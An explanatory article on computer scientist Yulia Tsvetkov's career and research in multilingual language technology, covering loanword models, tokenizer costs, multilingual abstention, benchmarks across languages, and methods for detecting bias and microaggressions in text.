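# Yulia Tsvetkov: career and research in language technology, from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Washington

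## Who is Yulia Tsvetkov, and what posts and honours has she held?

Yulia Tsvetkov is a computer scientist who works on language technology (programs that translate, summarise, classify or write text). She is an associate professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering in Seattle, where she leads a research group called Tsvetshop. Her staff profile, the University of Washington's *Yulia Tsvetkov*, lists her expertise as multilingual language technology, the ethics of AI, large language models and computational social science (the study of society through large bodies of data). On her own page at the university, she says the aim of all this work is to extend language technology beyond individual populations and across the boundaries of language and culture.

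Tsvetkov works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to analyse, translate or produce human language. On *User:Yulia*, her page on the website of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society, she wrote that she looks for hybrid solutions that combine machine learning with insights about human languages or the people who speak them.

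*Linguistic Knowledge in Data-Driven Natural Language Processing*, Tsvetkov's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives a short history of how the field came to depend on data. Researchers first tried to write down the rules of language by hand, but by the early 1990s it was clear that the resulting systems handled toy examples well and real text badly. Statistical methods, which extract patterns from large collections of text with far less manual work, replaced them. In the mid-2010s, neural networks, which learn to represent words as lists of numbers, displaced the older statistical methods. Each change brought better results, but in her view the field lost sight of its original purpose, a formal account of how language works, and the patterns inside the new programs were hard to interpret.

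This line of work includes language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict words and can then write and answer questions. Chatbots are built on large language models. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, called the pretraining data, and then adapt it to a task such as answering questions. Many of the model's abilities and biases come from the pretraining data.

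A low-resource language is one with too little digital text or labelled data for standard training methods to work well. Labelled data are examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as sentences paired with their translations. The term does not refer to the number of speakers, and whether it applies depends on the task. Tsvetkov has pointed out that Mandarin Chinese counts as resource-rich for machine translation but perhaps not for dialogue. Most languages are low-resource by any measure. In her thesis, she observed that the great majority of the world's languages barely exist on the web, and she listed tasks that purely data-driven programs of the time handled poorly, including translating African languages and parsing Cantonese. Six years later, in the Allen School's *NLP for all*, she made the same complaint about language models, whose inputs had come mostly from one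 dialect of English, although people speak more than 6,000 other languages.

### Education and posts

Tsvetkov connects this interest with her own history. In *Podcast episode* (Potts and Lim, 2022), an interview for a Stanford course on language understanding, she recalled growing up in Ukraine with Russian and Ukrainian and spending her later teenage years in Israel. She speaks Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew and English. Her first work in NLP was on Hebrew, then on Russian, and she thinks it taught her how differently languages need to be handled. She said it is "very wrong" to learn NLP as a subject centred on English.

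Tsvetkov took no NLP courses as an undergraduate at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. She then worked in industry for a couple of years, found it boring, and went back to university for a master's degree, without any thought of a doctorate or an academic job. At the University of Haifa she met Shuly Wintner, who became her adviser and whose passion for languages, she says, was infectious. It also helped that Israel had seven major universities, each with a strong NLP team, and a yearly conference that she attended before she had published anything.

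Her master's thesis, from September 2010, was about finding multi-word expressions in small parallel corpora. A multi-word expression is a phrase that behaves as a unit, often with a meaning that can't be predicted from its separate words, and a parallel corpus is a collection of texts alongside their translations. Scarce data has remained one of her subjects, and she was still publishing with Wintner in 2022.

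She went from Haifa to Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, where the Language Technologies Institute admitted her to a master's programme that leads on to a doctorate, with the option of leaving after two years. She stayed and completed the PhD in 2016 with a thesis on putting linguistic knowledge back into data-driven programs. Chris Dyer advised her and chaired her committee, which also included Alan Black, Noah Smith and Jacob Eisenstein. Black later became a frequent co-author, and Smith is now a colleague at Washington. Tsvetkov thanked Wintner in the acknowledgements for believing in her more than she did herself.

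CMU offered her a faculty job before she had graduated, and before Stanford offered her a postdoctoral position with Dan Jurafsky, a computational linguist. She accepted both, and spent only 11 months at Stanford. With the CMU job waiting, she was free to try something unfamiliar, and she learned computational social science, which led her to gender bias and the ethics of computing.

She joined the CMU faculty as an assistant professor in 2017. At her job interview the year before, people were already asking whether courses had to change now that neural networks were evidently going to last. Each time she taught her course on the core algorithms of NLP, she asked what to drop, including statistical techniques that every student had once learned. She also began including ethics in the syllabus, which she believes such courses hardly covered before 2017, and later taught a separate course on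 computational ethics.

In July 2021, after four years on the CMU faculty, she moved to the University of Washington as an assistant professor. She is now an associate professor there, according to the university's current profile, and an adjunct professor at CMU's Language Technologies Institute. By 2022 she was also a co-chair of the ACL's ethics committee, which was trying to unify the rules for ethics review across the society's conferences.

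Tsvetkov is also connected with Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024. Its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute funds joint work between AI researchers and scholars of subjects such as history, literature and archaeology. The institute's premise is close to her own interests. Schmidt Sciences' *Bridging the gap between humanities scholarship and AI capabilities* argues that current AI handles many languages, and cultural and historical variety, poorly. Schmidt Sciences' *Yulia Tsvetkov* lists her on the organisation's team, under the institute, but gives her no title. She does not seem to be a grant holder. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced $11 million for up to 23 teams that December, and she leads none of the projects, although the announcement names only the leaders. She is also not on any of the 11 teams in Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual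 Institute Development Awards* (2026), which lists every member.

### How Tsvetshop works

The name of Tsvetkov's group, TsvetShop, is a pun on "sweatshop". When Potts remarked in 2022 on how large it was, Tsvetkov answered that she had ten people and was not sure that counted as large. In October 2025 the group's website listed ten members, nine doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, all at Washington, though the group still described itself as having members at CMU too. Tsvetkov co-advised five of the ten, two with Yejin Choi and one each with Noah Smith, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Tim Althoff. This partly explains how a group of this size can publish on so many subjects, since many of its papers are partly the work of neighbouring groups.

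Tsvetkov exercises most of her control over her group when she chooses its members. She described to Potts and Lim a heavy interview process, in which she looks for passion about NLP, concrete research directions the applicant has already considered, and a high-level understanding of the field. She also looks for agency and enough kindness to fit in with the others. Students have considerable freedom once they join. She said she has no grand plan for the group and tries to find out what interests each student and help them become the best researcher they can be. She is open to students moving to a topic nobody had foreseen, unless she really dislikes the problem. In practice, though, she has already chosen people whose interests overlap with hers.

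She was frank that this way of working can be hard on new students. They could publish quickly by taking an easy problem, but hers usually start on hard, open-ended ones and may, in her words, "suffer for a year" before their first good paper appears. She feels guilty about this and goes back and forth on it, but on the whole she prefers such problems to competing for the top score on a benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare their programs). She advises beginners to choose the problem that interests them most, even if another would have more impact or be easier to succeed at. When she is stuck, she reads widely, and at conferences she goes to the talks furthest from her own work.

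Tsvetkov made the remark about people and papers when Potts asked whether industry tempted her. A large company could put her ideas into a product that millions of people use. She would not say never, since she had a mortgage to pay, but she preferred to work on long-term problems that were not tied to a product. She added that her students were the most important product of her work, ahead of her papers, and that this did not fit well with research in a company. This is her own account, and a student in the middle of that first hard year might describe it differently, but it is at least consistent with the publication record. On most of the group's papers, a student or another junior researcher is the first author and Tsvetkov is the last, the position computer scientists usually give to the senior member of a team.

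The website of Tsvetkov's group lists public and private funders, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US agency for basic research; DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the US military and intelligence services; the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory; the Sloan Foundation; and companies such as Google, Amazon Web Services and Adobe. When a student asked whether languages with non-Latin scripts are at a disadvantage, Tsvetkov replied that the script probably matters less than the source of the funding. Many researchers in the United States depend on DARPA, the NSF and companies, which favour particular languages of social and political importance.

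### Honours

Three of her honours are personal. The Sloan Research Fellowship is for early-career researchers, and the Sloan Foundation chose 118 from 51 institutions in the United States and Canada for 2022. The NSF's CAREER award supports junior faculty, and the Okawa award comes from a Japanese foundation for information technology. The other honours in the table below are for particular papers, and the last column gives the first author's name. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference, and the ACL's annual meeting has a similar standing in NLP. A dash means that neither the university nor the group gives the year of the award.

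| Honour | Year | Subject of the paper | First author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan Research Fellowship | 2022 | (personal) | |
| NSF CAREER award | – | (personal) | |
| Okawa Research Award | – | (personal) | |
| Wikimedia Foundation research award of the year | – | Social bias in Wikipedia biographies (published 2022) | Anjalie Field |
| ACL best paper award | 2023 | Political bias, from pretraining data to finished programs | Shangbin Feng |
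| ACL outstanding paper award | 2023 | Keeping track of what characters in a story believe | Melanie Sclar |
| ACL outstanding paper award and area chair award | 2024 | Abstention: a model's declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge | Shangbin Feng |
| ACL best social impact paper award | 2024 | A test of language technology on dialects | Fahim Faisal |
| NeurIPS best paper award | 2025 | Sameness in the answers of language models | Liwei Jiang |

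Her papers have also won prizes at smaller meetings. A study of polarisation on Indian and Pakistani social media was runner-up for best paper at a 2020 conference on social informatics.

Tsvetkov's role varied across the award-winning papers. She is the last author of both 2023 ACL winners, as well as the abstention paper and the Wikipedia study, so it is reasonable to see her as the senior researcher behind them. The dialect test and the NeurIPS paper came from wider collaborations in which she was one of several established contributors.

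When the Allen School announced the fellowship, less than a year after Tsvetkov arrived, its director, Magdalena Balazinska, called her "intellectually fearless." Balazinska credited her with combining technical creativity and a rigorous understanding of the communities who use a language, which agrees with what Tsvetkov had written about hybrid solutions.

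## How has she tried to make language technology work in more languages?

In her 2016 thesis, Tsvetkov argued that linguistics can make up for some of the data that most languages lack. A program that learns only from examples has to see a pattern many times before it can use it. Linguists have already described many such patterns, so a program that starts from their descriptions has less to learn. Tsvetkov did not want to go back to hand-written rules, so her programs took the list of patterns to look for from linguistic theory and learned from data how much each one mattered.

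She expected this to help even in English, since a billion-word collection still contains many words that occur only once or twice. Her thesis covers metaphor detection and the best order for presenting training text. The chapter on borrowed words is the most demanding test of her argument because it starts from so little data.

### Borrowed words

All languages borrow words, and loanwords make up between 10% and 70% of most vocabularies. Smaller languages often borrow from larger neighbouring languages that researchers have plenty of data for. Swahili, for example, took words from Arabic through centuries of trade across the Indian Ocean and the influence of Islam, and estimates of the Arabic share of its vocabulary run from 18% to 40%. If a program can work out that an unknown Swahili word came from a particular Arabic one, a translation system can use what it has learned about the Arabic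 word.

The difficulty is that words change as they enter a language. Native Swahili syllables end in a vowel, while Arabic syllables often end in a consonant. Swahili speakers therefore add vowels to Arabic words, and they also simplify double consonants and replace sounds that Swahili lacks. These changes are regular enough for a program to imitate. The model that Tsvetkov built with Chris Dyer, her adviser, does so in five steps. An Arabic form of the word for "book", which became *kitabu* in Swahili, passes through them as follows:

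1. The program converts the Arabic spelling into sounds. The spelling leaves out short vowels, so a pronunciation dictionary offers both *kitaba* and *kuttaba*, and the program keeps both.
2. It divides each pronunciation into syllables in several ways, such as *ki.ta.ba* and *ku.t.ta.ba*.
3. It applies the likely sound changes. Shortening the double consonant gives *ku.ta.ba*, and changing the last vowel gives *ki.ta.bu*. The vowel *u* is a good guess here because Swahili speakers tend to add *u* or *o* after consonants made with the lips.
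4. It tries removing Arabic prefixes and endings and adding Swahili ones, which produces forms such as *vi.ki.ta.bu*. It then discards anything that is not in a list of Swahili words.
5. It gives each remaining candidate a penalty and chooses the lowest.

The penalties come from Optimality Theory, an account of sound systems by the linguists Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky. In this theory, people say the form of a word that breaks the least important constraints. Some constraints keep a word close to its source, such as a rule against adding vowels. Others apply regardless of the source, such as a rule against ending a syllable with a consonant. The constraints are the same in all languages, but their ranking differs. A Swahili speaker who borrows *kitab*, another form of the Arabic word, must either end the word with *b* or add a vowel. In Swahili, the rule against ending a syllable with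 a consonant ranks higher than the rule against adding vowels, so the speaker says *kitabu*.

In the original theory, one breach of a high-ranking constraint outweighs any number of lesser breaches. Tsvetkov used weights instead, so that

penalty = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

where n₁ is the number of times a candidate breaks the first constraint and w₁ is the seriousness of that breach. The program learned the weights for Arabic and Swahili from 417 examples. This is more than the "few dozen" the thesis mentions elsewhere, but still very little by the standards of machine learning.

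The program works backwards from a Swahili word to its probable Arabic source. The sound changes alone cut the possibilities from about 787,000 Arabic words to an average of 857, and the program uses learned weights to choose among those. On 73 test words, it was right 48.4% of the time, compared with 29.3% when the weights were equal.

Tsvetkov then added the model to a translation system. Her Swahili–English system learned from at most 14,000 sentence pairs, while the Arabic–English one learned from 5.4 million. For an unknown Swahili word such as *safari*, the borrowing model proposed Arabic sources, the Arabic system translated them ("travel"), and the Swahili system could use the results as extra options. The last column below gives the largest gain in BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

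| Source and borrowing language | Accuracy of best simpler method | Accuracy of borrowing model | Largest BLEU gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to Swahili | 19.8% | 48.4% | 1.6 |
| Italian to Maltese | 64.4% | 83.3% | 0.8 |
| French to Romanian | 38.0% | 75.6% | 0.2 |

Translation improved only modestly despite the large gains in accuracy. With 4,000 sentence pairs, the Swahili score rose from 13.2 to 14.8. It would have reached 18.9 if every word for which the model proposed a source had been translated correctly. Tsvetkov went through 353 errors by hand and traced just over half to a wrong guess at the Arabic source. The model linked forms of the Swahili word for "never" to "Java", for example. Even a correct guess could produce a wrong translation, because meanings shift. The Swahili word for "floor", *sakafu*, comes from the Arabic for "ceiling".

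Each new pair of languages also needed pronunciation dictionaries and a person to work out the likely sound changes. Tsvetkov considered this a small effort, and it probably is for one pair, but it would be hard to repeat for thousands of languages.

### One model for several languages

Another thesis chapter, which Tsvetkov wrote with eight colleagues, introduced a "polyglot" language model. Nearly all language models at the time handled a single language. A shared model would let a language with little data benefit from the data in others. Most language models predict the next word, but theirs predicted the next sound in a word, because the International Phonetic Alphabet has one set of symbols for the sounds of every language.

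Along with the sounds, the model received a label for the language and 190 yes-or-no facts about its sound system. These include whether the language has exactly five vowels and whether it has two sounds that differ only in voicing, as *t* and *d* do.

The researchers measured the model by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next sound.

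| Training | Perplexity on Italian | Perplexity on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| The test language alone | 4.36 | 3.70 |
| Three similar languages, with no extra information | 5.73 | 4.14 |
| Three similar languages, with a label for each | 4.93 | 3.78 |
| Three similar languages, with labels and facts | 4.24 | 3.35 |

Mixing the languages without labeling them made the predictions worse, and adding labels only partly fixed this. The shared model beat the single-language one only when it was also given the linguistic facts. The thesis reports a 9.5% improvement, which is the figure for Hindi; for Italian it is about 3%. When the researchers added a fourth, dissimilar language, the Italian result worsened to 4.41, slightly worse than training on Italian alone.

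The sound representations from the polyglot model also raised the borrowing model's accuracy by about five percentage points for Romanian and four for Maltese. For Swahili, which had the most room for improvement, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.9%.

Later language models have confirmed the value of training one model on several languages, but not the need to supply it with linguistic facts. BLOOMZ, an open model from 2022, was trained on text in 46 languages, and developers of such models generally don't supply tables of sound systems. Tsvetkov told Potts and Lim in 2022 that a single model for several languages helps those with fewer resources. In her thesis, she called linguistics essential for building intelligent language technology, which now looks too strong for languages with plenty of text. Her narrower claim, that linguistic knowledge helps when data are scarce, is harder to dismiss,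 although her experiments were small and came before the models that would test it best.

She also wrote that linguistics helps researchers know which questions to ask. Her group's later work on writing systems is a good example.

### What a token costs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies charge by the token for both the question and the answer. A program usually chooses the tokens by frequency. It starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Common English words become single tokens, while a word in a rarer script can stay split into several. Text in some scripts also starts out in more pieces because each character takes several bytes. One sentence, for example, takes 43 bytes in English and 148 in Telugu, a language of southern India.

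Tsvetkov was the last author of *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). The team ran translations of the same sentences through ChatGPT's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Languages written in the Latin script needed the fewest tokens, and languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many.

Suppose a company charges $2 per million tokens, so that a customer whose English documents come to a million tokens pays $2. At the fivefold ratio, the same documents in Telugu would come to five million tokens and cost $10. The researchers found a similar effect on price in their own experiments, which covered 22 languages. Summarising news articles cost them up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English.

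Long sequences also left less room for other text, because ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including its answer. Putting a few worked examples before a question can often improve a model's answer, but most of the Telugu and Amharic news articles left no room for even one example.

Ahia and colleagues described a "doubled unfairness", in which people in poorer countries pay more for worse results. There is good evidence that they pay more, since costs tended to be higher for languages of countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The evidence on quality is mixed. Higher costs went with worse results in a fact-checking task (correlations of around −0.6), but in the two summarisation tasks the correlations were weak, and their direction depended on which statistic the researchers used.

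A shortage of training text is only part of the cause. When the researchers trained new tokenizers on equal amounts of the same content in each script, the differences shrank with larger vocabularies but did not disappear. They suggested that companies set prices by language or region, or charge by the character, as Google was already doing in a trial version of its PaLM 2 service.

These ratios describe ChatGPT in 2023 and may not match 2026 prices, since a company can change its tokenizer with any new model. But a larger vocabulary may not be enough to remove the gap. In *MAGNET*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried vocabularies of up to 250,000 tokens and still found that Indian languages needed far more tokens than English.

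MAGNET, which Tsvetkov co-authored, takes in raw bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary. For each byte, a small network estimates the probability that a segment ends there. The model averages the bytes in each segment into a single unit, does most of its computation on these units, and then converts the results back into bytes. Earlier systems of this kind were set to produce the same average segment length in every language, which still left Telugu in more pieces than English. MAGNET has a separate network for each script, each with its own target. An English word averages about 5 bytes, a Russian word 10 and a Telugu word 20, so a model set to produce one segment per word cuts Telugu text a quarter as often per byte as English.

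The researchers tested this on nine languages written in Latin, Cyrillic and Indic scripts. Indian languages needed almost five times fewer tokens than with the earlier systems or ordinary tokenizers, and MAGNET's best versions roughly matched or beat a slower model that processed every byte separately. The most accurate versions shortened the text less, and as compression increased, accuracy fell by an average of 5% in the Indian languages, whose speakers would save the most money, with little or no loss in the others.

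### When a model should decline to answer

Even when a model costs the same to use in two languages, it may know less in one of them and still answer with confidence. One protection is to have the model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), with Tsvetkov again as last author, tested whether abstention methods developed for English worked in other languages. Their main score was the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong.

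Existing methods did up to 20.5% worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. One method has the model give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. This failed in low-resource languages, where the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

In the method that Feng and colleagues proposed, the model answers the question, then comments on its answer in three related languages. It uses these comments to judge whether the answer is true, and abstains if it judges the answer false. The researchers found related languages by comparing descriptions of their sounds, grammar, ancestry and geography. Tsvetkov had used much the same kind of information to train her polyglot model, but here it guides the use of a model that has already been trained.

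The method improved results in low-resource languages by up to 9.2%. On encyclopaedic questions in these languages, GPT-4 scored an average of 67.8% with comments in related languages, 63.1% with comments in random languages and 61.7% with comments in English. Using related languages therefore helped, but the score was still below the 78.5% for high-resource languages. The gap narrowed when Aya-13B, a smaller model built for many languages, wrote the comments for GPT-4.

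Cultural similarity was a better guide to choosing languages than linguistic similarity. In a separate comparison, the researchers chose languages by the World Values Survey's cultural groupings, and the average for low-resource languages rose from 44.3% to 53.2%. The gaps between languages were widest on subjects such as US and European history and narrowest on subjects such as physics. The questions were machine-translated from English, so some of the gap may come from poor translation or the choice of subjects. GPT-4 and Aya-13B are old models by 2026 standards, and the gap could be larger or smaller in current ones.

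### Measuring the languages served worst

Tsvetkov thinks researchers overlook such gaps partly because of how they report results. Many tests cover dozens of languages, she told Potts and Lim, but an average across them hides the difference between English or French and the many languages with poor tools. She wanted researchers to measure fairness across languages as well as accuracy, which would draw attention to the couple of thousand languages in Africa that, by her account, have no tools at all. She did not think replacing English with another dominant language would help. English is unusual among the world's languages, and she would prefer the field to work on several language families.

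Song, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *GlobalBench*, put this idea into numbers. Tsvetkov was one of the 12 authors. They begin with a system's utility in each language, u, which is its performance divided by the best possible performance. They then calculate a weighted average,

M = Σ d·u, where d = n^τ / Σ n^τ

and n is the number of speakers. If τ is 1, each speaker counts equally, and if τ is 0, each language does. Take a system that scores 0.9 in a language with 90 million speakers and 0.1 in one with 10 million. Its average is 0.82 by speakers but only 0.5 by languages.

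The real differences were far greater. For recognising names in text, the average was 0.45 when weighted by number of speakers and 0.007 when every language counted equally. GlobalBench also uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when performance is equal everywhere and close to 1 when only one language has any support. A system that is equally bad in every language would also get a 0, so the coefficient has to be read alongside the average. Feng and colleagues used both measures to evaluate abstention, and comments in related languages scored best on both.

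GlobalBench can understate how well technology serves a language, because it counts a language as zero if nobody has submitted results for it. At launch, it had results for only 62 of the 6,671 languages it could accept. It listed Portuguese among the most under-served languages, together with Punjabi and Wu Chinese. Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers and is not short of language technology, so its place on the list probably reflects missing test results more than missing tools.

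A single score for a language can also hide differences in performance between its dialects. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024), which Tsvetkov co-authored, brought together tests for 281 dialects and other language varieties across 10 tasks. It found substantial gaps in performance between standard and non-standard varieties.

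## How does her work detect bias and manipulation in what people write, and how does she think it should be reviewed?

Tsvetkov took up computational social science at Stanford, and it became one of her main lines of research. She told Potts and Lim that it also helped her see why she cared about multilingual technology. In both fields, she wanted language technology to serve disadvantaged communities better. She combined the two interests in a study of Russian news, written with Dan Jurafsky (her host at Stanford), Shuly Wintner (her former adviser in Haifa) and three others.

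### Distraction in a Russian newspaper

A government can mislead newspaper readers by influencing which subjects a paper covers and how it presents them, even without inventing or banning stories. Political scientists call the first agenda-setting and the second framing, and both are harder to detect than a false story. In *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018) looked for them in more than 100,000 articles published between 2003 and 2016 in *Izvestia*, a widely read newspaper under strong government influence.

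The researchers suspected that *Izvestia* wrote more about the United States when the Russian economy was doing badly. They measured coverage by the share of articles that mentioned the US at least twice. That share had a correlation of −0.83 with Russia's GDP by year, −0.69 with GDP by quarter, and −0.54 with the monthly stock index. In 2008, US coverage was high even though GDP peaked, which the researchers attributed to the American financial crisis and presidential election.

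Two figures can drift in opposite directions for years for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore turned to monthly percentage changes and used a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series helps to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past can predict. The simplest version was

c(t) = α·c(t−1) + β·r(t−1)

where c(t) is this month's change in how often the paper mentioned the US and r(t−1) is last month's change in the stock index. The estimate of β was −0.35 (p = 0.03), so a 10% fall in the market predicted a rise of about 3.5% in mentions the next month. Changes in coverage did not predict changes in the market.

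Field and colleagues concluded that *Izvestia* used bad news about the US to distract readers from the economy. Their figures are good evidence about timing but provide little evidence about intent. American sanctions, for example, could lower Russian share prices and give editors a good reason to write about the US. The researchers had no leaked instructions to editors, and they did not compare *Izvestia* with an independent newspaper, which might have shown the same pattern.

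The content of the articles makes distraction more plausible. To study that content, the researchers started with about 11,900 English articles in which annotators had marked frames such as morality or security. They took the 250 words most typical of each frame, translated them into Russian, and replaced them with Russian words that appear in similar contexts. They counted an article as using a frame if it contained at least three words from that frame's list.

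After the stock market fell, articles about the US used more words connected with terrorism, weapons and enemies of the US. The researchers read a sample and found stories about American wrongdoing in Iraq, threats to Americans, and the weakness of American weapons. They chose the sample for its vocabulary, so it illustrates the strategy but doesn't show how common the strategy was. Some of the word lists were also doubtful. Two Russian speakers, asked to spot the one word in six that did not belong, were always right for the economic frame but averaged only 60% for morality, one of the frames most closely associated with the US.

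### Power, agency and sentiment

Tsvetkov's group also measures how a text portrays individual people. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, 2019) introduced a method that uses verbs to score each person's power, agency (control over their own actions) and sentiment (how favourably the writer presents them). In "The firefighter rescued the boy", for example, "rescued" implies that the firefighter is more powerful than the boy, acts by choice and is doing something good.

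Each verb gets −1, 0 or 1 on each dimension. The subject of the sentence gets the verb's power score and the object gets the opposite, so the firefighter gets 1 and the boy gets −1. The program then averages a person's scores over all the verbs attached to them. A verb's connotations can depend on the rest of the sentence, since a boy can deserve a reward or a punishment, so the program scores each verb in context with a classifier trained on human judgements.

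Field and colleagues applied this to 27,602 articles that mentioned #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment. The press was sympathetic to the women who made accusations but portrayed them as having little power. Institutions and men, including one of the accused, had the highest power scores. In a small check on 49 pairs of names, the program's choice of the more powerful one matched human readers' choice 71.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for counting how often each name appeared.

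Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), with Tsvetkov as last author, extended the method to Spanish and Russian in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*. They could not simply translate the English scores, because the power scores differed from local annotators' judgements for 38% of the Russian verbs and 51% of the Spanish ones.

Their opening example is Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, whom the authorities prosecuted in 1952 for being gay. He then underwent hormone injections, which the Allen School calls chemical castration. In English Wikipedia, Turing "accepted" the injections, which suggests he had little control, so the verb would score −1 for agency. In Spanish he "chose" them, and in Russian he "preferred" them, which can even imply that he liked the idea. Both verbs suggest a free decision and would score 1. If two other verbs in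 each article scored 1 and 0, his average agency would be 0 in English and 0.67 in the other two languages.

One sentence is little evidence about a whole encyclopaedia, so the researchers collected biographies of 1,340 LGBT people in all three languages. They matched each person with someone who was not LGBT but had similar Wikipedia categories, such as nationality and occupation. They needed this comparison group because English verbs might simply be more positive than Russian ones, so the last column below compares the two groups within each language.

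| Wikipedia edition | Verb used of Turing | Agency it implies | Biographies of LGBT people, compared with matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | accepted | low | Higher in power, agency and sentiment |
| Spanish | chose | high | Lower in all three, but only agency is statistically significant |
| Russian | preferred | high | Lower in all three |

The Turing sentence is an exception to the general pattern, since the Russian version gives him more agency than the English one. But the overall results agree with surveys of 174 countries, in which the United States ranked 21st for acceptance of LGBT people and Russia 120th.

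A low score is not always a sign of prejudice. According to the Russian article on Cleve Jones, an American activist, he received threats after saying on television that he had HIV, and two attackers tried to kill him. The program gave him low scores for power and agency because of this passage. The English article left the attack out, but a sympathetic editor might well have included it. The classifiers were also far from accurate, and even the best scored only between 42 and 59 out of 100. Park and colleagues recommended using the method to find articles for people to read, and advised against drawing conclusions from its output alone.

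Field and Lin (2021) applied this matching to gender and race in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, which won the Wikimedia award and had Tsvetkov as last author. If biographies of women are more often about actors, for example, a difference in wording may come from the occupation. They found that failing to control for such differences could change the conclusions and hide real biases.

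### Disagreement as a signal

All these methods depend on people's judgements of words. Those judgements are especially unreliable for microaggressions, which are remarks that convey bias against a group indirectly and often without intent. For example, "For a female, you've got backbone" sounds like praise, and Google's tool for detecting toxic language gave it a toxicity score of only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

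Tsvetkov was the last author of *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019), which began with 2,934 accounts from a website where people report microaggressions they have experienced. The accounts were useful for identifying types of microaggression but less suitable for training a program, because people may misremember the wording and recall some kinds more than others. The researchers wanted real examples from Reddit, but few posts there contain microaggressions.

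Researchers usually ask several people to label each post, combine their answers and treat disagreement as error. Tsvetkov's team noticed that annotators agreed about openly hateful remarks and about friendly ones, but their answers were "all over the place" when the bias was slight. Suppose three women rate a remark 6 out of 7 for offensiveness and three men rate it 2. Averaging the ratings to 4 makes the remark look mildly offensive and loses the difference between the women's and men's ratings. The team decided to look for such differences.

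The researchers asked paid annotators to imagine they had written a post and to rate a reply to it. The first batch included 59 known microaggressions about gender, 21 clearly offensive posts, 36 harmless ones and 1,007 chosen at random. Women and non-binary annotators tended to find the known microaggressions more offensive than men did, and this gap was significantly larger than the one for clearly offensive posts. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the gap and used it, along with one that predicted offensiveness alone, to choose more posts.

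Of 120 posts they selected this way and checked by hand, 13 (10.8%) were microaggressions, compared with 6 of 200 random posts (3%). But the classifier based on disagreement had found only 6 of the 13, and the one based on offensiveness had found 7. One likely reason is that some of the known microaggressions offended men more than women, and the classifier had learned to ignore these. The experiment therefore supports the idea that disagreement is informative, but not that it is better than offensiveness for finding microaggressions. Tsvetkov told Potts and Lim that she now sees disagreement as the paper's central idea and thinks the typology distracted readers from it.

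A later study of race, *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), also found that an annotator's background matters. Black participants drew on their own experience of bias to identify subtle microaggressions that non-Black participants often missed.

Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, looked for bias without asking anyone to label it. They trained a program to predict whether a Facebook reply was addressed to a woman or a man. If it predicts with high confidence that a reply was addressed to a woman, and the prediction has no innocent explanation, the reply may be biased. They used replies to 412 members of the US Congress and 105 other public figures.

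Most of the work was in ruling out innocent explanations, which they did in three ways:

1. **The subject of the original post.** "UR hot!" is an unwelcome reply to a post about tennis but a normal one to "Do I look ok?" The researchers estimated, for each post, the probability that a woman had written it. They paired posts by women with posts by men that had similar probabilities, and discarded the rest.
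2. **The person's other traits.** The data contained far more replies to female tennis players than to male ones, so the word "tennis" alone could give the answer away. A second network tried to work out which individual a reply was addressed to, and the researchers trained the main program to make that impossible.
3. **Openly gendered words.** They replaced words such as "woman" and "man" with "person", and removed names.

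Among the replies that the program most confidently linked to women, those to public figures were mostly about appearance and sex, while those to politicians were more varied and included words about strength, competence and family. The researchers also tested whether the program could distinguish reported microaggressions about gender from other kinds. With all the controls in place, it was right 57.0% of the time after training on replies to public figures and 49.9% after training on replies to politicians, compared with 49.8% for random guessing. Accuracy was not their aim, but these results are weak evidence that the program had learned to recognise bias. A reply can also be typical of what women receive without being biased.

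### Hate speech as a yes-or-no question

These results help explain why Tsvetkov objects to the standard way of detecting hate speech, in which annotators label single sentences as hateful or not and a program learns to copy their labels. In the May 2022 interview with Potts and Lim, she said that toxic language is a matter of degree and that hate speech is only its extreme. Condescension and objectification also do harm, and a program trained on slurs may miss them.

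The meaning of a sentence also depends on who says it to whom. Friends can say something to each other that would be hateful from a stranger, and communities have different rules. Her example was the phrase "Linux time", which is harmless in most places but breaks the rules of a forum for Microsoft users. Annotators bring their own biases, and so do the researchers who define what counts as toxic. Companies remove much of the worst material before researchers can collect it, and people who post such material use code words and odd spellings to get past the filters.

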